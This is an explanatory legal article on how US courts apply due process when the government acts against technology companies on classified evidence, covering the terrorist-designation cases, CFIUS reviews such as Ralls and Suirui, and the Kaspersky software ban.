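# Acting against technology firms on classified national-security evidence

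## How a government can act on evidence a company may not see

Governments sometimes block a company's purchase, ban its product or place it on a restricted list, citing national security. Some of these decisions rest on classified evidence, which the government restricts by law because its release could harm national security. The company must then answer an accusation that it can read only in part. Since 2001, American courts have developed a rule for what officials must show the company and what they may withhold.

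Under most regulation, a company can see the evidence against it. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the video app TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, through features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok may examine the investigation file and reply in writing before any final decision, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm*.

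The Pentagon has repeatedly named DJI, the Chinese drone maker, a "Chinese military company". The Secretary of Defense gave DJI a report, dated December 2024, explaining the decision. Judge Garcia (2026) recounted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Secretary had blacked out every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". DJI therefore could not read the grounds for that charge.

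### Why the evidence is secret, and where secrecy enters

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage they expect from its release. Often the fact itself is unremarkable, and officials want to protect the source who revealed it, such as an employee who talks to an intelligence service, or the method they used to learn it, such as intercepting a phone line. If an agency knows what a company's directors discussed in private, the company may be able to work out who talked from a date and a single phrase. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, Judge Sentelle (2001) repeated an older warning that a foreign counterintelligence specialist may learn a good deal about American intelligence gathering from papers that look harmless to a judge. The 2009 order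 also presumes that unauthorized release of material from allied governments does damage, and an ally that found its reports in a court file would have reason to send fewer of them.

A government can have legitimate reasons to redact even a harmless-looking sentence, such as protecting an informant. But an outsider can't tell that kind of redaction from one that hides a weak case.

Secrecy first arises when the agency makes its decision. Its staff compile a file, called the administrative record, which may include intelligence reports, press clippings and company filings. The unclassified record is the part that officials can lawfully show the company.

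Members of Congress can also hear classified evidence in closed briefings, where nobody is present to speak for the company. Some statutes require such private communication. The Secretary of State must privately notify congressional leaders seven days before designating a terrorist organization. (A designation is an official finding that places an organization or company in a legally restricted category.) The Secretary of Defense sends Congress the full list of Chinese military companies each year but publishes only the unclassified portion.

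Finally, the government may file classified evidence in court ex parte and in camera, which means that only the judge may read it, in private, without the other side or its lawyers. Congress wrote this procedure into the terrorism statute in 1996 and into the law behind the Pentagon's list in 2024. The procedure does not guarantee that the judge will read the evidence. In DJI's case, the government filed the full report this way, and the trial judge ruled for the government without examining it.

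### What due process requires, and when

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process, or fair procedure, and corporations count as persons for this purpose. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, a suit by a Chinese maker of laser sensors over the same Pentagon list, Judge Garcia (2026) set out three questions in order: has the government taken a protected interest, how much process does it owe, and when does it owe it? If a company cannot show that the government took a protected interest, the court does not reach the other two questions.

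A protected interest is the liberty or property that a company must show it lost, such as money in an American bank account. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that decided the main cases in this area, held in 1999 that a foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the United States has no constitutional rights.

Damage to reputation alone does not give a company a due process claim. This rule comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s, which Sentelle compared. In one, a Wisconsin police chief had liquor shops post a notice naming a person as an excessive drinker, which made it unlawful to sell that person alcohol for a year. In the other, police circulated a flyer of "active shoplifters". The person named as a drinker had a due process claim because the notice took away a legal right as well as a good name, while the supposed shoplifter had no claim because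 the flyer harmed only reputation. Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma-plus". For a technology company, the "plus" can be automatic exclusion from government contracts, or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

On how much process the government owes, courts turn to a case about disability benefits. A state agency wrote to a man named Eldridge in 1972 to tell him that it had tentatively found him fit for work. He disputed part of the finding by letter, and the Social Security Administration stopped his payments. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told courts to weigh three factors:

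1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, although a claimant in his position could wait more than a year after benefits were cut off for a decision following a hearing. He lost partly because the evidence was mostly doctors' reports, which a person can answer on paper, and partly because safeguards were already in place. The agency told claimants its tentative conclusion, summarized the evidence, let their representatives see everything it had relied on, and accepted new evidence in reply. Eldridge's supporters argued that the number of decisions reversed on appeal showed the process was inadequate. The opposing parties cited reversal rates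 ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because the system operated "on an open file basis" and claimants could keep adding evidence.

The same three factors apply in national-security cases, but the company cannot see all the evidence against it. This puts the second and third factors in conflict. The more evidence the company cannot check, the more likely it is that a mistake will go uncorrected, yet the government's interest in withholding that evidence is about as strong as any the law recognizes. The test does not specify how to weigh one factor against the other.

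The government must ordinarily give a company notice and a chance to reply before an action against it takes effect. Officials can act first if they show a particular need to, an exception the Pentagon later tried to invoke against Hesai.

### The rule from the terrorist-designation cases

The courts first had to apply all this to secret evidence in a case involving two linked Iranian opposition groups. The State Department had designated the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI) a foreign terrorist organization in 1997. In October 1999 it renewed the designation and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), which it considered the same body under another name. The designation froze any funds in American banks, barred certain members from entering the country and made it a crime to give either group material support. The statute gave neither group a right to see or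 answer the file beforehand. The file could include hearsay, press stories, material from the internet and classified reports.

The government argued first that the groups had no constitutional rights. But the NCRI had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed a small bank account. The PMOI had made little attempt to show its own presence in the country, but Sentelle found that it did not need to, because if the two groups were one, as the State Department insisted, both were present.

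On the three *Mathews* factors, the government argued that requiring the Secretary to consult other cabinet members and notify congressional leaders should reduce the risk of error. Sentelle answered that notice to Congress is no substitute for notice to the party that stands to lose something. The government's best argument was national security. The court said that the need to protect secrets affects what officials must disclose, but does not by itself justify disclosing nothing until the decision has taken effect. Later cases depend on this distinction. The court saw no obvious harm to foreign policy in sending a group a simple letter to tell it that the Secretary was considering a designation, set out the unclassified material and invite a reply.

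Under the rule that followed, officials who reach a tentative decision must give notice of it, identify the unclassified items they propose to rely on, and let the target answer, at least in writing, before the decision is final. The classified part goes to the judge alone. The groups won only these procedural rights, since the court left both designations in place while the Secretary went through the procedure. When the groups' case returned, the D.C. Circuit (2003) found that the Secretary had now fully complied with the Constitution, and it denied the petitions.

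Five years later the PMOI asked the State Department to take it off the list. It said it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003, and noted that Britain had removed it from its list. The Secretary refused in January 2009. The group received a heavily redacted 20-page summary only after that. The summary referred to 33 exhibits, many of them also largely or wholly blacked out. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the group had seen the unclassified material too late to rebut it.

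The judges did not accept the government's argument that the delay did no harm because the central evidence was classified and the group could never have answered it. They observed that the Secretary had decided on the record as a whole, and that a convincing answer to the unclassified part might have changed how she read the classified part.

Additional material that the government declassified while the parties were still writing their briefs gives that reasoning some force. One item was an allegation that the group had trained women in Iraq for suicide attacks in Karbala. The group called this implausible, but it was arguing the point to judges, who do not decide such facts, when it should have been able to argue it to the Secretary. The Secretary had not indicated whether she believed the report. Another item, on possible plans for an attack in Baghdad, included an acknowledgment that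 its ultimate sources were unknown. The D.C. Circuit told her to identify the sources she found credible and to explain which part of the statute each piece of information was meant to satisfy. The group was still on the list when the D.C. Circuit (2012) recounted these instructions two years later. The State Department removed it that September.

The 2010 ruling left open whether a decision "relying critically on undisclosed classified material" would satisfy due process. The judges noted that they had never decided this, because in every earlier case under the terrorism statute the unclassified record had been enough on its own to support the designation. Judge Henderson, who agreed with the result, thought earlier cases had already settled the question in the government's favor. She found substantial support for the Secretary's decision in the classified file alone, and joined her colleagues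 only because she could not be confident that the Secretary had relied on that file alone.

In 2014 the same court extended the rule to a commercial company, Ralls, which the President had ordered to give up its Oregon wind-farm projects, according to Midpage's summary of *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. In August 2026 Judge Garcia saw no reason to depart from the rule for the Pentagon's list, and Hesai won its case.

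### Deference, and the two kinds of claim

Even when a company has seen the unclassified record, courts defer to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the matter anew. Judges reviewing the Pentagon's list look for "substantial evidence", which requires only what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. They uphold a finding that meets this standard even if they would have reached a different one. In the terrorism cases, the court asked whether the Secretary, on the face of things, had enough information to reach her conclusion. It treated her finding of a threat to national security as a political question outside its power to review.

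Courts take the same attitude when the company is American. Anthropic, an AI developer, challenged the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. Early in the case, the D.C. Circuit would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment during an active military conflict, and in September 2026 it rejected the company's petitions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

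Judicial deference is easier to defend when both sides have been able to argue over the evidence. When the evidence is secret, the judge defers to a file that no opponent has tested. The D.C. Circuit came close to acknowledging this in 2010, when it said it deferred to the Secretary's fact-finding on the understanding that she had given the group a fair chance to respond.

A company can challenge a decision with two kinds of claim, which can have different outcomes on similar facts. In a constitutional claim, the company argues that it lost a protected interest without notice and a chance to respond. In an administrative-law claim, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act, it argues that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, lacked enough evidence, gave inadequate reasons or acted arbitrarily. An administrative-law claim does not require a protected interest, but Congress can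 sometimes bar it. The wind-farm case shows that a general bar on judicial review may still allow a constitutional claim.

DJI lost its constitutional claim and won, in part, its challenge to the redacted finding. Judge Garcia found that the company had not shown a protected interest on the theory it argued, so the lack of notice did not violate the Constitution. But the trial judge had upheld the redacted finding by piecing together a justification from other parts of the report and from the government lawyers' arguments. That violated a principle of administrative law, named after the Supreme Court's 1947 *Chenery* decision, that a court must judge an agency by the reasons the agency gave. Here those reasons were redacted, and they might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers stressed.

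The case therefore went back to the trial judge, who may now read the classified section and consider whether DJI or its counsel should have some access to it. The Pentagon has given no public reason for that finding, which makes it the kind of decision that the 2010 ruling left unresolved. But because DJI did not establish a protected interest, the constitutional question does not arise, and the judge can uphold the finding based on the classified section if it contains substantial evidence.

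## CFIUS reviews and the Ralls ruling

Ralls had to give up its wind farms after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for security risk. President Ford set up the committee in 1975, but its present powers go back to a 1988 law, Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which let the President investigate foreign takeovers. He soon delegated that work to the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

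According to CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025, the Treasury Department chairs the committee. State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security also have seats, as do the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland or farm businesses. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Labor take part without a vote.

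### How a review works

The committee mainly reviews mergers and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review some purchases and leases of land, and some smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The law calls these "covered transactions". A company incorporated in Delaware can still count as foreign if foreign citizens own it, which is why the law applied to Ralls.

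Most filing is voluntary. The parties can submit a declaration, a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. They have a good reason to file, because the government normally can't reopen a deal the committee has cleared, except in cases such as when the parties misstated something important. If they don't file, the committee can review the deal years after it closes.

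A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days. The President then has 15 days to decide on any deal the committee refers to him. Gaps in government funding pause these deadlines, and in 2025 they did so for more than 120 days in total.

While the review runs, the Director of National Intelligence draws on what the intelligence agencies know to analyze any threat the deal poses. Section 721 requires this analysis to be thorough and to include any known gaps in the intelligence. The committee then combines three judgments. The threat is the buyer's intention and ability to do harm. The vulnerability is whatever exposes the American business to harm, such as software it supplies to the military. The consequence is the damage to national security if someone exploited that vulnerability. Officials can often discuss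 the vulnerability with the American company, which knows its own products and customers. Classified material is more likely to concern the threat, because that judgment depends on the buyer's ties to a foreign government.

If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions, known as mitigation, such as limits on who can enter a site or handle certain data. If no condition seems adequate, the parties can abandon the deal, or the committee can refer it to the President.

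The President may block a deal, or order the buyer to sell after a completed deal, only if there is "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security. Other laws, not counting the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a sanctions law), must also fail to give him adequate means to deal with the threat. The word "might" sets a low bar, since the President needs no proof that the buyer has done anything wrong.

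Few deals get that far. The committee handled 347 covered transactions in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations), according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices, about 55%. It cleared 67% of all transactions within the first period, not counting days when the clock was stopped. Chinese investment accounted for more notices than any other country's, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

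By January 2026 President Trump had ordered two divestitures in his second term, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). He had used the same power against TikTok's owner in 2020, during his first term. In July 2025 he ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, a California video-display maker it had bought five years earlier. In January 2026 he gave HieFo 180 days to sell a digital chip business it had bought from the American firm Emcore. HieFo had paid only about $3 million for the business, and neither company had sought approval before closing, according to Mondaq's *White House Orders Divestiture of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation*.

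### What the parties are told

The President must announce his decision publicly, but the announcement may reveal very little. In his finding against HieFo, President Trump noted that a Chinese citizen controls the company and otherwise repeated the statutory test, as Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) shows. President Obama used almost the same wording about Ralls in 2012.

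The parties can't work out the concern from the statute either. Congress listed factors for the committee to weigh, such as effects on critical infrastructure and America's technological lead, but the list ends with any other factor the President or the committee thinks appropriate.

The secrecy of a review partly serves the companies, because the committee must keep their submissions confidential, including the fact that they filed. But as the courts read Section 721 in 2014, it gave them no right to see what the committee had gathered about them. Congress is told more than the companies are. If the committee recommends blocking a deal, it must tell Congress in the classified version of its annual report and give a classified briefing on request.

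Today the committee sends the parties what practitioners call a "due process letter". According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the committee uses it to set out its security concerns and, as far as it can, the unclassified information behind them. The parties can reply before the case goes to the President, but they don't see the classified intelligence. The committee adopted these letters because of the Ralls case, in which the company had received nothing of the kind.

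### Four wind farms near a bombing range

In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that an Oregon developer had formed to build wind farms in the north of the state. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson recounted the history in the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. Ralls was an American corporation, but its two owners, Dawei Duan and Jialiang Wu, were Chinese nationals. Duan was chief financial officer of Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer, and Wu managed its affiliate Sany Electric, which made wind turbines. Ralls said it looked for American sites where it could install Sany's turbines and demonstrate their quality to the local industry.

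The purchase gave Ralls easements over farmland and other local property, contracts to sell power to the utility PacifiCorp, agreements to connect to its grid, and permits to build turbines at approved locations. Three of the four sites lay within seven miles of restricted airspace and a bombing zone that the US Navy maintained. The fourth, Lower Ridge, lay inside the restricted airspace, and the Navy urged Ralls to move it to reduce conflicts with low-level training flights. Ralls moved it, but the new site was still within the restricted airspace.

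Ralls did not notify the committee of the purchase until June 28, three months later, and did so only because the committee had warned that the Defense Department would otherwise file a notice. In its 25-page notice, Ralls explained why it thought the deal posed no threat. It then answered questions and gave officials a presentation. According to Ralls, nobody told it what the main concern was.

On July 25 the committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, clear away stored materials within five days and stay off the sites. On August 2 it also barred any sale until Ralls had removed everything from the land, including concrete foundations, and given the committee ten business days to object to the buyer. The committee did not describe the threat or its evidence in either order.

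Obama prohibited the purchase on September 28. He gave Ralls 90 days to sell the four companies and forbade it to supply anyone else with Sany equipment for use at the sites. The equipment restriction suggests that officials worried about the machines as well as the owners, though nobody in the government confirmed this. The Treasury Department said the decision was specific to this transaction and set no precedent for other investment from China.

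Ralls had sued about two weeks before the order, and it now added the President as a defendant. The trial judge dismissed its claims that the President had exceeded his powers and had treated it unequally. In October 2013 she dismissed its due process claim too. She reasoned that Ralls had no protected interest because it had bought the companies knowing that the President might veto the deal, and had given up its chance to request a review first. She added that even if Ralls had such an interest, the notice it received and the presentation it made were enough to satisfy due process. The D.C. Circuit reversed her decision on July 15, 2014.

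### Why the court could hear the claim

Section 721 provides that the President's actions to suspend or prohibit a deal, and his findings about it, "shall not be subject to judicial review". The government argued that this covered everything he had done under the statute, including his choice not to share his concerns with Ralls.

Henderson applied a Supreme Court rule that judges should not read a statute as barring constitutional claims without "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress intended to bar them. She found no such evidence and held that the statute, on its most natural reading, shielded the final decision from review but allowed a challenge to the procedure that came before it.

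She relied on two older cases about compensation claims. In one, Congress had set up a commission to pay Micronesians for injuries in the Second World War and had made the commission's decisions "final and conclusive". A claimant complained that the commission had used secret evidence outside the record. The D.C. Circuit heard his case anyway, because Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims.

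The government cited a case about a federal judge whom a judicial council had disciplined. The court in that case refused to hear a constitutional claim because a committee of federal judges could already hear it, which made further court review redundant. Ralls had no such alternative. The government pointed to Congress, which received annual reports on presidential decisions under Section 721, but Henderson doubted that Congress, by requiring those reports, had meant to take over the courts' job of policing procedure.

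The government also called the dispute a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Henderson agreed that the courts could not second-guess the President's judgment that the purchase was a threat. But Ralls had instead asked for a chance to see and answer the evidence before the President made that judgment.

This distinction allowed the court to hear Ralls's claim, but it also limited what the company could win. A judge could require the President to follow a fair procedure but not overrule his judgment about the wind farms.

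### Property, and what Ralls had to be given

Henderson looked to Oregon law, which treats both a share in a limited liability company and an easement as property. Ralls's rights had "fully vested upon the completion of the transaction", so due process protected them.

The government replied that these rights had always been contingent, since everyone knew the President could undo the deal. It cited a 1981 Supreme Court case about the Iranian assets that President Carter had frozen, in which an American company had attached Iranian property under a federal license that the government could revoke at any time. Henderson distinguished that case because the company's interest came from the revocable license, whereas nothing in Oregon law made an easement depend on the President's approval. She accepted Ralls's point that the federal government can't escape due process by announcing in advance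 that it may take property away.

Ralls did not waive its rights by closing the deal before filing with the committee. The committee's rules made filing voluntary and allowed it before or after a deal.

Henderson took the required procedure from the terrorist-designation cases. Those cases had entitled an Iranian opposition group with a small bank account to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Henderson reasoned that Ralls, whose interests the trial court had valued at $6 million, was entitled to the same. Ralls's meetings with officials did not make up for the withheld evidence, because without it the company could not tailor what it said to the government's concerns.

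The government argued that the earlier cases applied only to their statute, under which the unclassified file would become public anyway. Henderson answered that the Constitution had required the disclosure whether or not the file would become public. But she accepted that the President did not have to reveal his own thinking, and that it would be enough for the committee to give Ralls a fair procedure before sending the President its recommendation.

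Henderson dealt with the question of classified evidence much more quickly. The record did not show what kind of evidence the government had used, so the judges asked its lawyer to be ready to explain at the hearing. He said the committee and the President had relied on both classified and unclassified material. Henderson repeated the court's 2001 position that classified information belongs to the executive, and that the judges would not force the executive to breach the security it must protect. Due process, she wrote, "does not require disclosure of classified information supporting official action".

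This is a broad statement with little argument behind it. Henderson did not apply the *Mathews* factors separately to the classified file, or ask whether Ralls could have received an unclassified summary of it. She also did not address the question the court had left open in 2010, which she had thought was already settled in the government's favor. The legally safer reading of the sentence in *Ralls* is that the government may withhold the classified papers, and that the court has yet to decide whether a decision can rest on them alone. The sentence could also be read more broadly, as adopting Henderson's view.

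The court also revived Ralls's challenge to the committee's own orders. Obama had replaced the August order after 57 days, and under the timetable then in force no such order could last more than 90 days. That was too short for the courts to fully review a challenge, so the judges let the claim proceed even though the order had lapsed.

### The documents and the settlement

Henderson sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, but she did not strike down Obama's order. The trial court then told the committee to hand over that material and to log anything it withheld under executive privilege, with its reasons, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Ralls would submit its rebuttal, and the committee would make a new recommendation to the President.

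The government first raised executive privilege at the appeal hearing, and it might have used it to withhold much of the unclassified file. But it claimed privilege over parts of just two documents and released a large volume of the rest, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. So much of what Ralls had not seen in 2012 had never needed protection.

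Ralls and the committee settled in 2015. According to North American Windpower's *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government*, the committee agreed to let Ralls sell the development rights to a buyer the committee had previously objected to, whom Ralls named as Dr. Xieuxin Tang. Ralls still had to leave the projects, but it gained a say in who bought them. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Ralls's reply to the evidence should have changed the outcome.

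### Buyers who file before closing

Most buyers notify the committee before closing, when they have a contract to acquire a company but do not yet own it. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) doubted that the ruling would directly help these buyers, because Henderson had stressed that Ralls's rights vested when the deal was complete.

A signed merger agreement could still count as property, because it is a contract and Henderson cited an old Supreme Court statement that valid contracts are property. She also saw no sign that Ralls would have received a better procedure if it had filed earlier. But merger agreements often make closing conditional on the committee's approval, and those agreements contain the contingency that Henderson could not find in Oregon law.

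If the ruling protects only completed deals, a buyer who closes without telling the committee has a stronger constitutional claim than one who asks permission. That would be a strange rule for a system that depends on voluntary filing. Not filing is still a poor strategy, because the buyer can face a forced sale years later, as Suirui and HieFo did.

The due process letters have made the gap less important in practice. In August 2024 the committee wrote to Japan's Nippon Steel and to U.S. Steel, which it had agreed to buy, to explain its concerns about the deal before it closed. A buyer whose deal has not closed may still lack a constitutional right to such a letter. If so, the committee could stop sending these letters, or disclose less in them, without violating *Ralls*.

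### When the real reason is classified

Ralls alleged that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the western part of the same restricted airspace. The government's lawyer conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood nearby. Henderson inferred that the committee's order rested on more than the sites' location. The other factor could have been the owners, the equipment or the exact position of the sites, and the evidence for it could have been classified. In that case, Ralls might have lost even if it had rebutted all the unclassified evidence.

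Ralls could not have asked a judge to check the classified evidence. Judges can test most of the findings behind a terrorist designation against the classified file, but Congress has barred courts from reviewing the President's findings under Section 721. The classified evidence may therefore go untested by anyone outside the executive branch, except through questions that members of Congress ask in a closed briefing.

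The unclassified file can still expose a plain mistake, such as a wrong shareholder or an outdated contract, but more often it will help a company to bargain. Ralls had earlier moved one site after the Navy told it what the problem was. If it had known that officials were worried about, say, Sany's turbines, it could have offered to use another make. A company can rarely disprove a prediction about what its owners might do, but it can sometimes remove their opportunity to do it. Freshfields advised clients in 2026 that once the committee has identified a risk, negotiating conditions usually works better than disputing that the risk exists, unless the committee has clearly misunderstood a fact.

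### Suirui and the test of the letters

No court seriously tested the committee's letters until Suirui failed to sell Jupiter. Military and infrastructure customers use Jupiter's products to display many data feeds across a wall of screens. Suirui had bought Jupiter in 2020 without notifying the committee, which asked for a notice in 2024. The committee concluded that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. Freshfields identified the company with that right as China Mobile, the Chinese telecommunications company.

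Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell, and the committee extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026, according to the complaint that the Department of Justice filed that month. With that complaint, the department asked a court for the first time to enforce an order under Section 721. It also asked the court to put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager, during the case.

Suirui and Jupiter argued that the order was unconstitutional because the committee had sent them only a summary of its evidence. They said *Ralls* entitled them to the unclassified record itself. On May 26 the trial court rejected this argument and appointed the receiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found that the committee's letters had disclosed both its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had been able to respond.

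The companies had a fair point about the wording. Henderson required "access to the unclassified evidence", and a summary provides less than that because the reader can't check what its writer left out. A company loses little if the official's letter copies out each unclassified fact and names its source, but it is not much better off than Ralls was if the letter only describes the concern in general terms. The May ruling was also preliminary, since the court had to decide only whether the government was likely to win.

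The two companies appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and the trial court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. On June 17 the receiver reported that Jupiter would run out of cash by about mid-July. So even if the companies eventually won on procedure, little of the business might be left to recover.

### Court review since 2018

Congress rewrote much of Section 721 in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). The act kept the bar on reviewing the President's decisions and findings, but required anyone suing over an action or finding under the section to file directly in the D.C. Circuit. Ralls had litigated for nearly two years before that court ruled.

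FIRRMA also set the procedure for giving judges secret evidence. If they decide they need classified or otherwise protected material from the record to resolve a challenge, the government submits it ex parte and in camera, and they keep it under seal. The judges can therefore see more than they saw in *Ralls*, but the company can't, and FIRRMA gives its lawyers no right to read the material even if they hold security clearances.

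Going directly to an appeals court has a disadvantage for companies as well. After *Ralls*, a trial judge supervised the release of documents and the log of withheld ones. Appeals courts seldom do that kind of work, so a company that disputes what the committee withheld may find it harder to get the file examined item by item.

In the Suirui case the government argued that under the 2018 rule a company could raise due process only by suing in the D.C. Circuit. The trial court disagreed, because Suirui was the defendant and had not brought a "civil action challenging" the order, and because Congress had not clearly barred defendants from raising constitutional defenses. Katherine Rooney and Steven Levy defended that result in *The Right to Raise Due Process Defenses in CFIUS Enforcement Actions*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. They noted that when Congress passed the original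 law in 1988, its negotiators had expected courts to review some matters in enforcement suits, such as whether the Attorney General had acted in time. For now a company can sue first in the D.C. Circuit, or it can wait for the government to sue it and then defend itself before a trial judge, at the risk of losing control of the business as Suirui did.

President Biden blocked the merger of Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel on January 3, 2025, and the companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit within days. Unlike Ralls, which had complained that it could not see the evidence, the steel companies mainly argued that the evidence had not mattered. They argued that the review was a sham because Biden, to win the support of the steelworkers' union, had publicly opposed the merger months before the committee finished its work.

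Their case could have settled two questions that *Ralls* left open. Because the merger had not closed, the judges might have had to decide whether a signed agreement is a protected interest. They would also have had to decide whether due process requires the President to keep an open mind. The second question comes close to the limit Henderson set in 2014. A court can ask whether the company had a real chance to be heard, but if it asks whether the President truly believed there was a threat, it is reviewing the finding that Congress barred courts from reviewing.

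The D.C. Circuit never ruled on either point. Trump ordered a new review of Nippon Steel's merger in April 2025 and allowed the merger that June, subject to a national security agreement with the government. Rooney and Levy observed that a due process victory may be short-lived, because the President can follow the proper procedure and issue the same order again. They thought such claims most useful when the presidency changes hands during the lawsuit, as it did during Nippon Steel's, since the new administration may see the risk differently.

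## Kaspersky and China Telecom: removing software and network firms

CFIUS reviews investments, so the government uses other laws to remove foreign suppliers that have sold in the United States for years. It has done this to Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company, and to China Telecom (Americas), the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned phone company. In both cases officials looked at classified evidence but said the unclassified evidence was enough. Their main argument was about what a foreign government could make the company do.

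### The 2017 directive against Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs access to almost everything on a computer, and its maker updates it constantly. A hostile maker could copy files, install malicious code disguised as an update, or let a particular virus through. Kaspersky said that more than 400 million users relied on its technology. Federal agencies' active licenses were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of the American subsidiary's yearly U.S. sales, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

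In May 2017 six intelligence chiefs told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable using Kaspersky's products on their own computers. On July 18 the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security and offered any information it wanted. The department thanked him in August and said it would be in touch shortly. It did not contact him again until September 13, when Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ordered federal agencies to remove his company's products.

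Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017). The directive did not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, because the department has no power to issue such orders for them.

The law behind the directive requires only a "known or reasonably suspected" security risk. Duke pointed to the software's deep access, the automatic transfer of users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there, and Russia's record of cyberattacks. She also cited company officials' ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that let the security service, the FSB, compel companies to help it. She wrote that these risks existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products. She said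 the unclassified information supported her decision and that classified information she had reviewed supported it further.

### What Kaspersky could answer

Duke wrote to Eugene Kaspersky on the day of the directive and invited a written reply. Two weeks later the department gave the company's lawyers the 21-page internal memorandum behind the decision. Kaspersky replied at length on November 10. Officials had refused to meet the company until they received its reply. On November 29 they met to discuss the reply and the company's proposals for reducing the risk. On December 6 Duke confirmed the directive without changes. Her staff supplied about 18 pages of answers to Kaspersky's arguments.

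On paper this resembles the procedure that *Ralls* requires. In its complaint against the department, Kaspersky Lab (2017) argued that the chance to reply was an illusion because the damage was immediate. Some agencies removed the software before the 90 days ended. On November 14 Jeanette Manfra, the official who wrote the memorandum, testified that she had not yet reviewed Kaspersky's reply. Several shops also stopped selling the products. Another senior official had publicly called the directive "a fairly strong signal" to consumers.

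Kaspersky also complained that the department kept adding material the company had no chance to answer. Duke's final decision drew on a report about Russian law by Peter Maggs, a professor at the University of Illinois. The report was dated December 2, after Kaspersky's only meeting with officials and four days before the decision.

The department could easily have avoided much of this complaint. It could have sent Eugene Kaspersky its concerns during the eight weeks between his letter and the directive, and Kaspersky Lab (2018) later argued in a brief that nothing in the record suggested urgency. The trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, described such directives as a tool for acting quickly on predictions about changing threats. Although the need for speed explains why the department has this power, it doesn't explain why the department had to use it before hearing from a company that had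 already offered to talk.

Kaspersky also objected that the department relied overwhelmingly on news reports, some with anonymous sources. Manfra had testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of any federal system. Her memorandum for the final decision included a section titled "No Need for Evidence of Wrongdoing".

### Congress's ban and the 2018 ruling

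Days after Duke's final decision, President Trump signed a defense law that banned all federal use of Kaspersky products and services from October 2018. Section 1634 of that law went further than the directive by covering national security systems and products that Kaspersky had developed only in part. It also changed the legal dispute, because Congress generally does not have to give a company notice and a hearing before it passes a law.

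Kaspersky filed one suit against the directive, claiming a denial of due process, and another against the statute. Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both in May 2018, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), in an opinion by Judge David Tatel. The suit against the directive failed because the statute banned everything the directive did and more, so cancelling the directive would not help the company. Neither court therefore decided whether the department had given Kaspersky a fair chance to reply or had enough evidence.

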